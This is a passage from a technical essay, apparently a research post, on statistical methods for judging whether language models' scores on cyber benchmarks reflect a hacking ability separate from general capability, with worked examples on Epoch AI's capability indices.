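Ruan and colleagues wanted the components in order to predict scores on other tests. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from the computing power that went into training it, and works within a single family, since families differ in how efficiently they use that power. Ruan and colleagues replaced computing power with a model's three component scores, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. Their observational scaling law is

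score = *h* × σ(β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, *h* is a constant between 0.8 and 1, and the analyst estimates α and the β weights from the data. They kept three components because three covered most of the variance and gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, which is a more practical rule than parallel analysis.

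They estimated the weights from weaker models and then predicted the scores of stronger ones. This worked better than predicting from computing power or model size, even on tasks where other researchers had described ability as appearing suddenly at a certain scale. They also published predictions in May 2024 and report that these held up that September against models released in the meantime. That is better evidence than a good fit to old data.

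Two of the predicted tests, AgentBench and AgentBoard, measure agentic ability. Component scores from ordinary question-and-answer and coding benchmarks accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2, with weights estimated only from weaker models. The coding benchmark HumanEval had a large weight for both tests. So agentic skill in 2023 and 2024 seems to have followed from general and programming ability, though the check used only two held-out models for AgentBench and one for AgentBoard. The same equation can be used to predict scores on a hacking benchmark.

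### Factor analysis and the tests' own errors

PCA summarises all the variance in a table of scores, while factor analysis separates the variance a benchmark shares with others from the variance specific to it. Factor analysis writes the table as **B** = **LF** + **E**, where **F** holds each model's factor scores, **L** holds the loadings and **E** holds the errors specific to each benchmark. PCA uses the same structure but leaves out **E**. This is a disadvantage for cyber scores, because the effects of a benchmark's awkward harness or unusual prompt then end up in the capability estimates.

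Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks, none of which tested programming or hacking. They found three factors that together explain 82% of the variance, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The model fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, where researchers normally want at least 0.90. They expected a poor fit with so few models, and a second method that copes better with small samples gave similar factors.

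Burnell and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, went with higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). A training choice that raises one factor and lowers another is good evidence that the two are distinct, and better evidence than the share of variance they explain. A similar test for cyber ability would be interesting. The three factors correlate with each other, so the 33% of variance explained by the largest isn't comparable with the share explained by a first principal component. Much of what PCA would assign to general capability shows up in those correlations instead.

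*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers far more models. It starts with 3,862 from a public leaderboard of open models and keeps 591 after removing near-copies. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45–0.50 for human cognitive tests. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

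They had planned for four narrower abilities, modelled on human intelligence research: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The estimates included negative variances, which are impossible. A parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model didn't fit well. They settled on a general factor plus a weaker one shared by the reading and knowledge tests. They note that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. Here it would have missed the weaker factor, as expected when a strong general factor leaves little variance for anything else.

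*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also used parallel analysis and found only one factor, on which every benchmark loads above 0.76. According to the paper, this is evidence for general capability but also a weakness of current testing, since it means many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest component or factor | Narrower components or factors |
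|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (factors correlate) | Three in all: comprehension, reasoning, language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Reading and knowledge |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Reasoning; programming |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created in 2023 or later | About 50% | Claude models against others (borderline) |

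### Does the main component measure ability or size?

Analysts name components by interpreting their weights, so a component called "programming" could represent something else that varies in the same way. Kearns (2025) argues that this has happened with general capability, and that the dominant component in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. The argument is in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

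Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which include logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by the factors. The logarithm of a model's parameter count accounts for about 47% of the variation in that dominant factor. Kearns then let model size influence the factors directly and converted the scores to a form of log-odds. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, leaving two of similar size (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

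That conclusion goes further than Kearns's results. When he converted the scores without including model size, the factors came out almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion itself seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size added little. Size also doesn't explain most of the correlation between the subtasks, which fell only from an average of 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed what parameter count predicts from each subtask.

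He also expected PCA's components to generalise badly to new tasks, because PCA has no term for the tests' own errors. To check this, he withheld each subtask in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and predicted the strongest models' scores on the withheld one. His method had a lower average error than PCA (1.16 against 1.47) and was more accurate on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). The theoretical point about errors still seems right to me, but this experiment doesn't show that it matters much in practice.

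If the main component partly reflects model size, it can still predict hacking scores well, because larger models tend to be better at most things. That tendency is also one reason a general factor exists. But the link to size would be one more reason not to treat the component as a single faculty inside the model. Kearns's correction is hard to apply to the leading models, which matter most here, because companies rarely publish their parameter counts.

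### The item response model behind the ECI

Epoch's main index uses a method from educational testing, where students often sit different exams of different difficulty. In the item response model that Epoch AI uses, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point.

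Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
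| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Taking log-odds of both sides gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a*(*C* − *D*). The log-odds of 20% and 80% are −1.39 and 1.39, so a model has to gain 2.77 / *a* points to go from 20% to 80%. In this form the item response model is also a single-factor model, with *C* as the factor and the slope *a* serving as the loading.

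For example, a model that gets 60% on both benchmarks has log-odds of 0.41 on each. Its WeirdML score therefore implies a capability *C* of 145.4 + 0.41 / 0.08, or about 150.5, and its ARC-AGI score implies about 147.3. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate is about 147.7, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure, because ARC-AGI is steeper and so gives a more precise estimate.

Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, using Bayesian methods that give a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the average of its capability range, with a 90% interval around it. The only inputs are benchmark scores, so release date, developer and computing power have no direct effect. The calculation uses only the scores that exist and doesn't fill in missing ones. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near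 0% or 100% give little information about its capability.

Each benchmark also has its own noise level, σ, and the standard deviation around a predicted score *m* is 2σ√(*m*(1 − *m*)). For a benchmark with σ = 0.10, this is 10 points at a predicted score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. A residual of 8 points is therefore ordinary at 50% but more notable at 90%.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predictions, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as reference points. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's measure of how long a software task a model can complete. Epoch estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so a model's ECI can shift when new results for other models arrive. Comparisons between cyber scores and the ECI should therefore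 use ECI values from a single edition.

### What a pool of general tests can't show

An item response model that gives each language model a single capability score will do so even if one score is not enough. When a benchmark disagrees with the others, the calculation gives it a shallower slope or a higher noise level, which reduces its influence on the index. This is desirable in a general index, but it makes a benchmark that measures a separate ability look like a noisy one. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

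PCA can find more than one ability, but only abilities that several benchmarks share. If 40 benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on general capability and share nothing else, every pair correlates at 0.64. One of them could be a hacking test that also has a loading of 0.5 on a cyber factor, which would account for a quarter of the variance in its scores. Because no other benchmark depends on that factor, the hacking test would still correlate with the rest at 0.64, and the correlation table would be the same as it would be without a cyber factor. The first component explains 65% of the variance in both cases.

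Replacing three more of the general tests with hacking tests helps little. The four hacking tests now correlate with each other at 0.89, but the second component has a variance of only about 1, or 2.6% of the total. With 100 models, the threshold from parallel analysis would be about 2.3, so an analyst would discard the component as noise. The analyst could honestly report that a single dimension fits the data well, even though a quarter of the variance in every hacking score comes from something other than that dimension.

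The published studies are closer to the case with one hacking test or none. Ruan and colleagues used eight benchmarks, but no security benchmark. Epoch lists the benchmarks that carry most of the weight in its two components, and none of them tests hacking. Ilić and Gignac did include some multiple-choice questions about computer security, but these tested knowledge, and they averaged them with questions on marketing, global facts and miscellaneous topics. The resulting score correlates at 0.98 or more with their scores for ethics and health, so any difference between models in security knowledge was unlikely to show up in it.

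These studies therefore provide a good measure of general capability, but their high percentages are almost no evidence of whether hacking is separate from it. To find out, an analyst has to examine several cyber benchmarks as a group, which is one use for the Cyber ECI, the index that Epoch estimates from cyber benchmarks alone. In the invented example, once general capability is held fixed, two hacking tests have a large partial correlation of 0.69, but nobody could calculate it from a table with only one hacking test.

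## Testing whether general scores account for cyber scores

An analyst with several cyber benchmarks in the score matrix and a general index built from other tests can check whether models that score higher than the index predicts on one hacking test also tend to do so on the others. Raw correlations can't show this, because almost any two benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Two hacking tests that correlate at 0.8 are therefore only slightly more alike than a typical pair of benchmarks.

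The choice of models also affects the correlation. METR's measurements of task length cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a short enough period that benchmarks can rank them differently. If one hacking test correlates with general capability at 0.9 and another at 0.5, the first may just include models from a wider span of years.

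According to Kearns, psychologists usually ask instead that tests of one ability correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Hacking tests meet the convergent requirement almost automatically. The procedure below checks whether they meet the discriminant one.

### The procedure

1. Convert every score to log-odds, after correcting for ceilings and refusals.
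2. For each cyber benchmark, fit a straight line across the models: log-odds score = α + β × *G* + *e*, where *G* is the model's general index and *e* is its residual.
3. For each pair of cyber benchmarks, correlate the residuals of the models they share.
4. Repeat step 2 with coding scores and non-cyber agentic scores as extra predictors, and correlate the new residuals.

If the general-only hypothesis is right, the correlations in step 3 should be close to zero. If the shared factor is coding or agentic skill, they should be positive in step 3 and close to zero in step 4. If there is a cyber-specific factor, they should remain positive in step 4.

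The fitting in step 2 is routine. Epoch AI publishes a logistic curve of each benchmark's scores against the ECI, and a logistic curve becomes a straight line in log-odds. Step 1 needs more care. In the results Epoch AI collected for CyScenarioBench, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure, so that 0 out of 20 becomes ln(0.5 / 20.5) = −3.7. For multiple-choice tests among the predictors, Kearns subtracts the guessing rate first. A score of 40% on four-option questions has log-odds of −0.41 without this correction and −1.39 with it, because guessing alone would earn 25 of the 40 points.

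The general index must not contain the tests under examination. Krakauer extracted a general component from five benchmarks, removed it from the same five, and found that seven of the ten leftover correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftovers add up to roughly zero, and a model that scores higher than predicted on one benchmark has to score lower than predicted on others. With five tests, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. His positive correlations, such as 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, are more interesting because they differ from that baseline.

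An index that included the hacking tests would hide a cyber factor in the same way. The published ECI is suitable here because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch builds the Cyber ECI by first refitting the index with 34 additional cyber benchmarks, so the capability estimates from that joint fit would be the wrong predictor.

### A worked partial correlation

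The correlation between two sets of residuals in step 3 is the partial correlation of the two tests with general capability held fixed. It follows from three ordinary correlations:

partial correlation = (*r*AB − *r*AG × *r*BG) / √((1 − *r*AG²)(1 − *r*BG²))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cyber test A correlates at 0.93 with the general index and test B at 0.92. If the tests shared only general capability, they would correlate with each other at 0.93 × 0.92 = 0.856. The denominator of their partial correlation, controlling for the general index, is √(0.1351 × 0.1536) = 0.144.

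| Correlation between A and B | Excess over 0.856 | Partial correlation | 95% interval with 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.66 | 0.19 to 0.88 |
| 0.87 | 0.014 | 0.10 | −0.45 to 0.60 |

A difference of 0.08 between two very high correlations is enough to change the leftover component from strong to almost none. The intervals use the standard conversion of the partial correlation *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 4) for *n* models and one control, or 0.30 for 15 models. The raw correlation is also uncertain. An observed 0.95 among 15 models has an interval of about 0.85 to 0.98, which includes 0.87, so a result as strong as the top row could occur even if the bottom row were the true pattern.

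Step 4 can mislead because a few coding tests don't fully measure coding ability. In the invented coding-or-agentic example at the start, the two cyber tests share coding skill but no security skill, and their partial correlation was 0.46 with general capability held fixed. Adding that example's one coding benchmark as a control lowers the correlation to 0.21, and using the average of three equally good coding benchmarks instead lowers it to 0.10. An analyst who controlled for only one benchmark might mistake the remaining correlation for security skill.

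### Why two cyber benchmarks are too few

One cyber benchmark is not enough to separate hacking ability from the quirks of that benchmark. Two benchmarks give only one residual correlation, which is not enough to estimate both of their loadings on a cyber factor. A residual correlation of 0.48 could mean that both loadings are 0.69, or that one is 0.5 and the other 0.96. It could also reflect something that only those two tests share, such as a common author.

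At least three benchmarks are needed to solve for the loadings, because three benchmarks give three residual correlations for three unknown loadings. If the correlations are 0.48 (A and B), 0.40 (A and C) and 0.30 (B and C), then A's loading is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8, B's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and C's is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Fitting one factor to three benchmarks is still a weak check, since one factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly. A fourth benchmark, D, makes the single-factor explanation testable. If D's residuals correlate with A's at 0.56, D's loading must be 0.7, so its residuals should correlate with B's at 0.42 and with C's at 0.35. If they don't, a single cyber factor is the wrong description.

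### Bifactor models

A bifactor model does the regression and the residual correlations in one fit. It gives every benchmark a loading on a general factor and another on a factor for its group, and it assumes that the factors don't correlate with each other. For a cyber benchmark,

score = λ × *g* + κ × *c* + *e*

which is the general-only equation with one more term, where *c* is the cyber factor and κ is the benchmark's loading on it. The expected correlation between two standardised cyber tests is λAλB + κAκB. Regression on the general index aims to remove the λ part, and the correlation among the residuals is an attempt to see the κ part. The bifactor model estimates *g* from the benchmarks themselves, along with the error in each, and doesn't treat an index as exact.

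The plain version allows each benchmark only one group, which is too strict for hacking tests. CyberGym requires a lot of ordinary programming, and if it can't load on the coding factor, the cyber factor will probably absorb that shared skill. The cyber tests should therefore also load on the coding and agentic factors, but the coding and agentic tests should not load on the cyber factor. The analyst fits this model with and without *c* and measures how much worse the fit is without it. The result will still depend on which other tests are in the matrix. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between studies that found three factors and those that found one partly to sets of tests that leave out relevant abilities, and a matrix with no agentic tests would have the same problem.

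A good fit can also be misleading. *AI Cartography* (2026) compared six possible factor structures on individual answers from more than 4,000 open models to six benchmarks, and tested how well each predicted answers left out of the fitting. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single general factor scored 0.90. Adding an independent factor for each benchmark, as in the bifactor model, raised this to 0.95. Letting those benchmark factors correlate matched the observed correlations slightly better but lowered the predictive score to 0.77, a sign of overfitting.

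The paper also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The flexible ones often still fitted well, so a good fit didn't depend on the groups being real. An analyst can test a cyber factor the same way, by labelling a random set of benchmarks "cyber", equal in number to the real cyber benchmarks, and refitting, then repeating this a few hundred times. If cyber ability is a separate factor, the real set should fit better than nearly all the random ones.

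The instruction-following factor in *AI Cartography* is a useful example of a convincing group factor. It hardly changed with model size once general capability was accounted for, but it was much higher in models submitted with a chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation's turns. General capability showed the opposite pattern, rising steeply with size. Two factors are more believable when they have different causes than when they merely fit the table of scores better than one factor does.

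### When the index is imperfect

The most serious problem with the regression is that general capability can't be observed directly. The index only estimates it, so controlling for the index removes only part of the effect of general capability on cyber scores.

Take two cyber tests that depend on true general capability and nothing else, each correlating with it at 0.95. Suppose the index also correlates with true general capability at 0.95, which would be very good. The two tests then correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and each correlates with the index at the same 0.9025. The partial correlation is

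(0.9025 − 0.8145) / (1 − 0.8145) = 0.47

This example has no cyber factor, yet the result is as large as the 0.46 that a real cyber factor produced in the earlier invented example.

Noise in the index flattens the fitted line, so on both tests the regression predicts scores that are too low for the strongest models and too high for the weakest. Some general capability therefore stays in the residuals, where it looks like an ability shared by hacking tests.

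Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) give an everyday example in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days, and the correlation between them disappears once an analyst controls for recorded temperature. They simulated 120 days for which the analyst had only people's ratings of how hot it felt. Controlling for those ratings reduced the correlation from 0.49 to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. The false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

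Collecting more data makes this error worse, because a larger sample estimates the wrong quantity more precisely. In the invented cyber example, an analyst would find a significant partial correlation about 40% of the time with 15 models, 87% of the time with 40, and nearly always with 100. More data does help with nearly every other problem in this section.

A related mistake would be to argue that cyber and coding are separate skills because each predicts some third outcome, such as success on a cyber range, when the other is held fixed. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of the same thing, each 80% reliable and with a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. They calculate that with 300 observations, this argument would lead more than 65% of the time to the false conclusion that the two measure different things.

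Their remedy is to include the measurement error in the model. A structural equation model, which estimates unobserved quantities and the relations between them together, can estimate this error when there are several indicators of each quantity. They tried this on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires that both measure extraversion. Ordinary regression suggested that the two extraversion scales contributed separately to many everyday behaviours, but in the structural model they almost never did. Applying this method to cyber scores means using a bifactor model or something close to it.

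If there is only one index, an analyst has to assume how accurate it is and repeat the calculation over a range of assumptions. Applied to the first row of the earlier table, where the partial correlation was 0.66, this gives:

| Assumed correlation of the index with true general capability | Partial correlation of A and B |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.97 | 0.45 |
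| 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 |

The case for a cyber factor in this example depends entirely on whether the index's correlation with true general capability is above about 0.95. One way to estimate that correlation is to split the non-cyber benchmarks into two halves and build an index from each. If the halves correlate at 0.85, the standard correction for test length gives the full index a reliability of 2 × 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.92. The square root, 0.96, is the full index's estimated correlation with true general capability, and the partial correlation drops to about 0.31. The 0.96 is probably still too high, because the halves can share an error that inflates their correlation, for instance if a developer trained on questions from both.

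### Everything rises with release date

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks. In Krakauer's sample, a straight-line trend in release date explained from 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Removing the trend from 19 models lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, so release date doesn't account for most of the correlation in his sample.

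Controlling for general capability removes much of the effect of release date. The rest comes from other things that improved over the same period, such as the agent software around the models or the amount of security material in post-training. Cyber residuals that rise with release date on every cyber benchmark would suggest such an effect. Adding release date to the regression, or comparing only models released within a few months of each other, corrects for a simple trend.

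A linear date control may be too simple for cyber scores. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, so the date term should at least be allowed to curve. A date control will also remove a real cyber component along with the false ones if developers have been steadily adding security training. A factor that appears only without the date control is evidence that cyber scores rose faster than general scores, which doesn't show that some models are better at hacking than equally capable models from the same period. Results with and without the date control are both worth reporting.

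### Several models from one developer

Models from one company share data, methods and often a harness, so their scores aren't independent evidence. Ruan and colleagues found that within most model families the main capability component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, which explains over 90% of its variation, so a third model from such a family adds little to a table that already includes two. *AI Cartography* found that the person or organisation that submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores, compared with about 4% for the model's architecture.

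Suppose 15 models come from three developers, five from each, and the residuals of two models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on each cyber test. By the usual formula for clustered data, the 15 models carry as much information as 15 / (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 5 independent models. With five independent models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.66 runs from −0.83 to 0.99.

The analyst can see this problem by colouring the residual plot by developer. If one company's models sit together in the top right corner and the rest show no pattern, the apparent cyber factor is just a difference between that company and the others. A stricter analysis subtracts each developer's average residual and checks whether the remaining differences between its own models still agree across hacking tests. This may be too strict, because differences between companies are the most likely source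 of a real cyber factor. After finding a component that separates Claude models from others, Epoch AI distinguished a "deep" world, where one ability drives everything, from a "contingent" one, where developers must work on each ability separately and happen to work on them all. Epoch AI's analysis treats the component as slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, a company that cared more about security would produce models with a cyber surplus, and subtracting the company's average would remove that surplus. If a surplus appears only between companies, the analyst needs other evidence of what those companies did differently.

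### Few models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used only benchmarks with results for more than 100 models, which it treats as a requirement for valid factor analysis. Cyber benchmarks have results for far fewer models. The security company XBOW reported results for six models on its private web test, and Epoch AI's comparison of benchmark rankings accepted pairs of benchmarks with only five models in common.

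An analyst needs about 36 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.46, and about 86 to detect one of 0.30. Each further control variable raises the requirement by about one model, which hardly matters with 80 models but does with 15. Some cyber tests may also correlate by chance. Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, and about five of those would pass a 5% significance test even if no pair were truly correlated. It is better to choose one summary in advance, such as the average residual correlation, and compare it with the averages obtained by shuffling the residuals between models.

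A single model can also decide the result in a small sample. Krakauer dropped each of his 19 models in turn and measured how far the general component rotated. The average rotation was 1.9 degrees, but leaving out DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 5.6 degrees. Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate to have a similarly large influence on a cyber analysis, so repeating this test is a minimum check.

Choosing models well helps more than adding more of them. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 models from representative families were enough to predict scores usefully, though establishing a new factor is harder than predicting a score.

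### A narrow range of ability

Studies of frontier models compare systems with similar general capability. This narrower range lowers correlations with the index, just as it lowers the share of variance that a first component explains. In the example with no cyber factor, halving the spread of general capability would lower each test's correlation with the index from 0.90 to 0.70.

The correlation between general and cyber scores can be lower in a recent, narrow sample of models than in an old, wide one even if hacking skill has not started to separate from general capability. If the correlation falls but the residuals in log-odds stay the same size, the drop comes from the narrower sample. Comparing typical residuals is therefore safer than comparing correlations or the percentage of variance explained. Adding weaker and older models to the table also helps, provided they ran under the same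 conditions as the strong ones.

Companies also choose which models to release and which scores to publish. Kearns points out that this selection makes it doubtful that there is a stable population of language models to sample from. The standard intervals assume such a population, so they are probably too narrow even when calculated correctly.

### Agent skill that looks like hacking skill

Agentic skill seems to set Claude models apart, and most hacking tests are agentic. This skill could therefore make residuals correlate across the hacking tests, producing a "cyber factor" that reflects agentic skill.

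Comparing the cyber residuals with residuals on other agentic tests can show whether this has happened. Besides OSWorld, the component that distinguished Claude models had large weights on The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse (operating a computer) and Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a video game). None of these tests requires hacking. If cyber residuals correlate with residuals on those tests as strongly as with each other, the shared factor is agentic skill.

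A real cyber factor should affect scores on both agentic hacking tests and cyber tests without an agent, such as one that asks for an exploit in a single reply. A weak correlation between the two wouldn't rule the factor out, because a skill such as recovering from a failed exploit may appear only when the model can try again. But a factor that appears in every agentic hacking test and in no other kind of security test is hard to distinguish from a harness effect. The best way to separate them is to give the non-cyber agentic tests the same harness and budget as the cyber ones, so that any benefit from the format also raises the control scores.

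### Predicting models and developers left out of the fit

Results that pass all these checks on the current models can still fail on the next one. The strictest check is to hide some scores, predict them, and measure the errors. Hiding models at random makes prediction too easy, because a hidden Claude model would have similar models left in the data. The analyst should leave out one developer at a time, estimate every weight from the other developers' models, and predict the omitted models' scores on cyber test A.

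Each hypothesis corresponds to a different way of predicting a model's score on a cyber test. The first uses only the general index, the second adds coding and agentic scores, and the third also adds the model's scores on the other cyber tests. If adding those cyber scores reduces the prediction error for models from developers left out of the fit, the cyber tests share something that the general, coding and agentic scores don't capture.

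An imperfect index can also produce this improvement. In the example with no cyber factor, adding test B would explain over a fifth of the variance in test A that the index left unexplained, because B is another measurement of general capability. A history quiz that measured general capability as well as B does would help just as much. The analyst should therefore rerun the last version with B and C replaced by two non-cyber tests that track the index about as closely. Only the accuracy that the cyber tests add beyond what the substitutes add counts as evidence of a cyber factor.

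Holding out models by release date is a harder version of the same check. The analyst fits the weights on models released before a given month and predicts the scores of those released afterwards, as Ruan and colleagues did when they published predictions for future models. This guards against adjusting the analysis after seeing the results, but it requires extrapolating to newer models, and if a benchmark saturates in the meantime, good predictions will look bad.

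## How frontier models' cyber scores compare with their general scores

Early comparisons of dangerous and general ability tested knowledge rather than hacking. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the first principal component of ordinary benchmark scores as each model's general score and correlated it with scores on a range of safety tests, including WMDP. Models with higher general scores tended to answer more of WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions correctly. This raw correlation is consistent with all three hypotheses. The Cyber ECI comes closer to answering the question because it draws mostly on practical hacking tests.

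### How Epoch builds the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI builds its mathematics and software engineering indices from the relevant benchmarks in its general pool. That pool contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch builds the cyber index in two stages. It first adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the pool and refits the item response model to all the scores, which gives each cyber test a difficulty and a slope on the same scale as the general tests. It then holds those difficulties and slopes fixed, discards the non-cyber scores, and finds the capability value for each model that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its predicted and actual cyber scores.

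Suppose one cyber test has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, and another has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.3. A model scores 60% on the first, which implies a capability of 157.0, and 40% on the second, which implies 158.7. The capability that best fits both scores is about 158.2. If the model's general ECI is 155, it has a cyber surplus of about 3 points.

The second stage weights each score equally, whereas the general ECI estimates a noise level for every benchmark and gives noisier ones less weight. This matters because some of the cyber scores are very coarse. For example, OpenAI reports each of its 15 internal cyber ranges only as a pass or fail. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of benchmarks has about fifteen entries, but it comes to exactly 34 if each range counts as a separate benchmark. If Epoch counted that way, nearly half the benchmarks are private tests that only OpenAI's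 models have taken, and an OpenAI model's cyber index would depend heavily on them.

Epoch estimates uncertainty by taking 200 versions of the joint fit and, for each version, drawing ten random resamples of each model's own cyber scores. The 90% interval is the middle 90% of the resulting 2,000 estimates. A model needs only two cyber benchmarks to get a value, so some intervals are based on very little data.

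### What the rescaling hides

Epoch AI scales every domain index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on its general index. Every domain index therefore rises by exactly 20 points between those two models, which came out in June 2024 and August 2025. Even if hacking skill had grown twice as fast as mathematical skill over that period, both indices would show the same rise. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against using the domain indices to compare long-term progress between domains.

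The method can still detect a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models that moves from below its general score to above it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies the method and finds that, across most generations, Anthropic's models score higher on the software engineering index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both have mathematics scores within a point of their general scores.

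The two reference models can distort later comparisons, because by construction they have no surplus or deficit in any domain. Suppose GPT-5 was slightly weak at hacking for its general ability, with a cyber capability of 148 before rescaling. Stretching the scale to put GPT-5 at 150 would also raise the scores of stronger models. A later model with a cyber capability of 160 before rescaling and a general ECI of 160 would get a Cyber ECI of 130 + 30 × 20/18, or 163.3. That 3.3-point surplus would come entirely from GPT-5's weakness, and a cyber surplus in all the newest models could have the same cause.

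### Months ahead of the cyber trend

In its June analysis, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to Cyber ECI scores since early 2025 and measured how far the newest models were from it. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about whether Anthropic's model was exceptional.

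Most of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. The lead is mainly in building exploits and sustaining long attacks. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, so those tests could barely distinguish it from GPT-5.5.

Being ahead of a time trend is different from having a residual. A model can be 7 months ahead at hacking because it is 7 months ahead at everything, and its cyber scores would then be exactly what its general capability predicts. The surplus is roughly the difference between the two leads:

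cyber surplus ≈ months ahead on the cyber trend − months ahead on the general trend

This works only if both indices rise at a similar pace, which the rescaling roughly ensures, and if both trend lines describe the same sort of model.

### The same models on the general scale

Epoch AI publishes general ECI values for models up to August 2026, along with a trend line through the models that set a new record when they came out. The line rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and Epoch AI's page for it gives an ECI of 167. The last column below converts each model's distance from the line into months.

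| Model | Release (2026) | General ECI (90% interval) | Trend on that date | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 157.1 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 158.2 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 159.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 160.1 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 161.5 | −3.2 |
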